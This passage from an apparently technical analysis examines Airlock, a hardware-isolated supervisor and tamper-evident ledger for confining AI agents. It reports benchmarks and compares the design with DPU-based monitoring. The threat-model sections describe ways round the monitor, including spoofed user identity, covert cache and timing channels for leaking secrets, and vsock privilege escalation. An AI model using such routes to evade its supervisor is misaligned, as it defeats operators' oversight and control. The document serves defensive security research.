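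1. The script opens the file, and the workload VM's kernel sends the request to the Airlock VM. A policy engine there checks the path and records whether the script may read or write the file.
2. The script writes the line. The workload VM's kernel keeps it in a cache, and the script continues.
3. When the kernel empties the cache, its driver puts the data and a write request in the shared memory and signals the Airlock VM.
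4. A program in the Airlock VM submits the request to the policy engine. If the engine allows it, the program writes the data to a directory on its own disk and returns a reply.
5. A logging service, the *agent ledger*, adds the write to a summary for that open file. The script does not wait for this.

A hostile kernel in the workload VM can't skip the fourth step, but it can misreport which user made the request. The policy engine gets the user's identity from that kernel and applies stricter rules to the agent's user than to the machine's administrator. An attacker could presumably claim to be the administrator and avoid the stricter rules. The administrator's rules would still apply, so an operator should make those strict too.

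### One new HTTPS connection

If the script then contacts GitHub, the request takes a different route:

1. The broker passes the request to the supervisor over vsock, and the supervisor checks it as in ordinary OpenShell.
2. The ledger writes a record of the connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
3. Once the service returns a signed receipt, the Airlock VM opens the connection through a physical network card that it controls directly, and the supervisor sends the request with the real credential.
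4. The reply returns through the supervisor and the shared memory.

The connection waits for its receipt because nobody can take back data after it has left. An outage at the ledger service would therefore stop the agent from opening new HTTPS connections.

### A log that survives the supervisor

The ledger also records file operations, DNS queries and the policies in force, and sends these records to Azure in batches, by default every two seconds. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so a verifier can detect a missing or altered record. During quiet periods, the ledger adds a record every ten seconds to distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

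An attacker who took over the Airlock VM (level 4) could read the credentials, ignore the policies and write false records from then on, but could not rewrite entries already stored at Azure. Only records of the last few seconds of file accesses, DNS queries and unencrypted web requests would be at risk. A very busy batch could also lose some details, because one Azure entry holds at most 8 KiB. If the records don't all fit, a digest and a count of those left out remain. This setup is still much stronger than the one in the published runs of Tracekit Box, where the signing program and its key were on the same host as the sandbox.

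### Measurements on a board without CCA

Abdollahi and colleagues could not test Airlock on CCA hardware because no commercial CCA processor was available, although their paper ends by naming NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as CCA-capable processors. They checked Airlock's functions in QEMU, then measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small computer whose processor lacks CCA. *OpenCCA* (2025) describes the software that emulates CCA on this board. The emulation doesn't include the hardware's page checks, so the tests estimate Airlock's speed but provide no evidence that its isolation withstands an attack.

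Sending a signal and receiving a reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds through the RMM, compared with 38.5 through the host. Small messages between the agent and supervisor were also slightly faster than in a single virtual machine, with a 64-byte exchange taking 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3. But a 256 KB exchange took 374.5 microseconds instead of 171.8, and socket throughput was 51–70% lower. The slowest transfers still ran at 4.1 Gbit/s, faster than the board's 2.5 Gbit/s network card.

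Most file operations were no more than 14% slower than direct disk access. The exception was a test that waited for each 4 KB write to reach the disk, in which throughput fell by 35% and the median delay rose to 2.5 times the baseline. Databases often write this way, so the paper's summary figure of "under 15%" is too low for them.

The researchers then ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock. In the table, local time excludes waiting for the language model and for remote services such as web search.

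| Type of task | Total time without Airlock | Total time with Airlock | Increase in local time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 66.7 s | 64.3 s | 8% |
| Memory and calculation | 86.0 s | 95.8 s | 33% |
| Network | 104.3 s | 114.1 s | 57% |
| All | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 33% |

On average, tasks took 7% longer with Airlock, and 11% longer with the ledger turned on. A task opened about 15 HTTPS connections, and each waited roughly a quarter of a second for its receipt. The disk tasks finished sooner with Airlock, but only because the agent happened to take fewer steps.

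Part of the slowdown may have come from how the researchers divided the board's processors and memory. Without Airlock, everything ran in one virtual machine with three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory. With Airlock, the agent's virtual machine had two virtual processors and 2 GB, and the Airlock VM had the rest. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, so a run in which the agent gave up early would have counted as fast.

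### What Airlock leaves out

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, misuse of services that the policy allows, and denial of service from their threat model. A hostile host can therefore stop the supervisor, though doing so also cuts off the agent's files and network.

Some covert channels remain. The workload VM still exits to the host when it reads or changes certain device settings, and a hostile workload could encode data in those accesses or their timing. It could also signal through shared caches or by competing for other shared hardware. On current Arm designs, the host can even observe part of the signalling between the two VMs that is meant to be hidden, and preventing this requires a newer interrupt controller, GICv5. An agent with an accomplice on the host could therefore still leak a short secret, such as a password.

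The Airlock VM's code is another weak point. The VM runs a full Linux kernel, which by default directly processes vsock messages from the workload VM. As described earlier, researchers have found serious flaws in Linux's vsock code. If the agent could reach such a flaw, an attacker might be able to go from level 2 to level 4 without first taking over the host.

### Attacks on confidential computing

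Airlock also depends on the processor and its firmware. Recent attacks, usually from a hostile host, have broken several assumptions behind AMD's and Intel's designs.

*Untrusted firmware can undermine the security processor.* Schlüter and colleagues showed that a host with hostile start-up firmware could misconfigure connections inside AMD processors, so that the page table protecting SEV-SNP guests was set up incorrectly. The host could then read and write guest memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes only a possible loss of integrity, but the researchers and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* also report a risk to confidentiality. AMD began releasing fixes in November 2025, before the public announcement in April 2026.

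Sharing a core with the host can expose a guest to attack. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) report in *StackWarp* that hostile code on one thread of an AMD core could alter the execution of an SEV-SNP guest on the core's other thread. They recovered a private key, bypassed password checks and ran code in the guest's kernel. AMD has released microcode fixes. Turning off simultaneous multithreading also prevents the attack.

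This design depends on the trusted firmware having no serious bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review of the TDX module with Intel. The review found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. One vulnerability gave the host access to a guest's entire decrypted state, even after the guest had passed attestation, according to CRN's *Intel*. Intel fixed all five but disclosed three more flaws in the module in August (Intel, 2026).

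Google Cloud reported in April 2026 that a flaw in AMD firmware could let a hostile host use the IOMMU to write to an SEV-SNP guest's memory, which is supposed to be protected from device writes. Google had already applied a mitigation.

This design depends on attestation keys staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan processors. An attacker with that secret could presumably sign a false report that a server had the latest fixes.

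AMD and Intel also leave some attacks outside their guarantees. Researchers showed in 2025 that a device attached to a server's memory could reveal encrypted data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. An agent can't attach hardware to a server, so this matters more to customers who distrust their cloud company than to operators who distrust their agents. Side channels are more relevant to these operators. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses a way for the host to infer a guest's data from the guest's use of shared caches, and leaves the defence to software in the guest.

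Most of these attacks would not help an agent confined to the workload VM. It would first have to escape to the host and attack the Airlock VM from there, so Airlock can add a useful barrier even on imperfect hardware. CCA's absence from this list is weak evidence of its safety, because researchers had no commercial CCA processors to attack.

### A second machine or a DPU

Airlock and NVIDIA Sentry both keep the security monitor outside the host's control but differ in what they can observe and what they require.

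| | Airlock | NVIDIA Sentry on a DPU |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | CCA firmware, plus the Linux kernel, supervisor and device programs in the Airlock VM | The card's firmware, operating system and monitoring software, plus the systems that manage the card |
| View of the workload | Each file request and network connection, but not the processes inside the workload VM | Traffic that crosses the card, and processes listed in host memory |
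| Hardware | A processor with CCA | A server with a BlueField-4 card |
| If the host is hostile | Policies for each agent still apply, but the host can stop both machines | Network rules still apply, but the card can't reliably tell agents apart |

Airlock is better than a DPU at enforcing different rules for different agents on a hostile host, because the firmware fixes which workload VM each Airlock VM serves. But with Airlock, the agent and supervisor share a processor, which makes side channels possible. A DPU avoids this, and one card can serve every agent on a server.

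Airlock's overhead also grows with the number of agents. If each agent needed an Airlock VM as large as the one in the tests, 1,000 agents would require an extra 1,000 virtual processors and about 1 TB of memory. A production version could probably use less, but it would still add a lot of memory for agents whose tools often need only a few megabytes.

Moving Airlock to today's cloud servers would take more work. Abdollahi and colleagues expect that Intel could add the functions Airlock needs to the TDX module, but think SEV-SNP would be harder. On either platform, the supervisor could instead run at a higher privilege level inside the agent's confidential machine. Agents that need a GPU pose another problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that CCA's protection doesn't automatically extend to a separate graphics card's memory.

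Airlock's policy checks could also run on a DPU, which would combine the two approaches. The CPU would have to verify the DPU and protect the link to it, and the workload would need to have no other path to files or the network.

### Memory that the DPU cannot read

The processor also applies its page checks to devices, so DOCA Argus can't read confidential memory. If an agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, Argus can still find the VMM on the host but can't list the programs inside the guest.

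If the agent ran in an ordinary virtual machine and only the supervisor were protected, Argus could read the agent's memory again. But a hostile host could also read that memory and give the agent a network connection that bypassed the supervisor. The operator has to choose between inspecting the agent from the card and protecting it from the host, unless something inside the protected area inspects the agent.

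00SEVen's inspection program runs on AMD processors at the guest's highest privilege level, where the guest's own kernel can't alter it. CCA has no such levels within a guest, so *RealmEye* puts the inspection code in the RMM. Unlike a DPU, the RMM can read the guest's registers and pause the guest so that its memory doesn't change during a scan. The results go to the guest's owner in encrypted form.

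A hostile host could warn malware in the guest that a scan was about to start, giving it time to hide. *RealmEye* counters this by having the RMM schedule scans without notifying the host. In a simulator, RealmEye detected a real piece of Linux malware that hid processes and altered the kernel's system call table.

This method could give Airlock the process list it lacks, but it would add code to the RMM, which protects every confidential virtual machine on the server. A flaw in the inspection code could expose both the Airlock VM and the agent being monitored.
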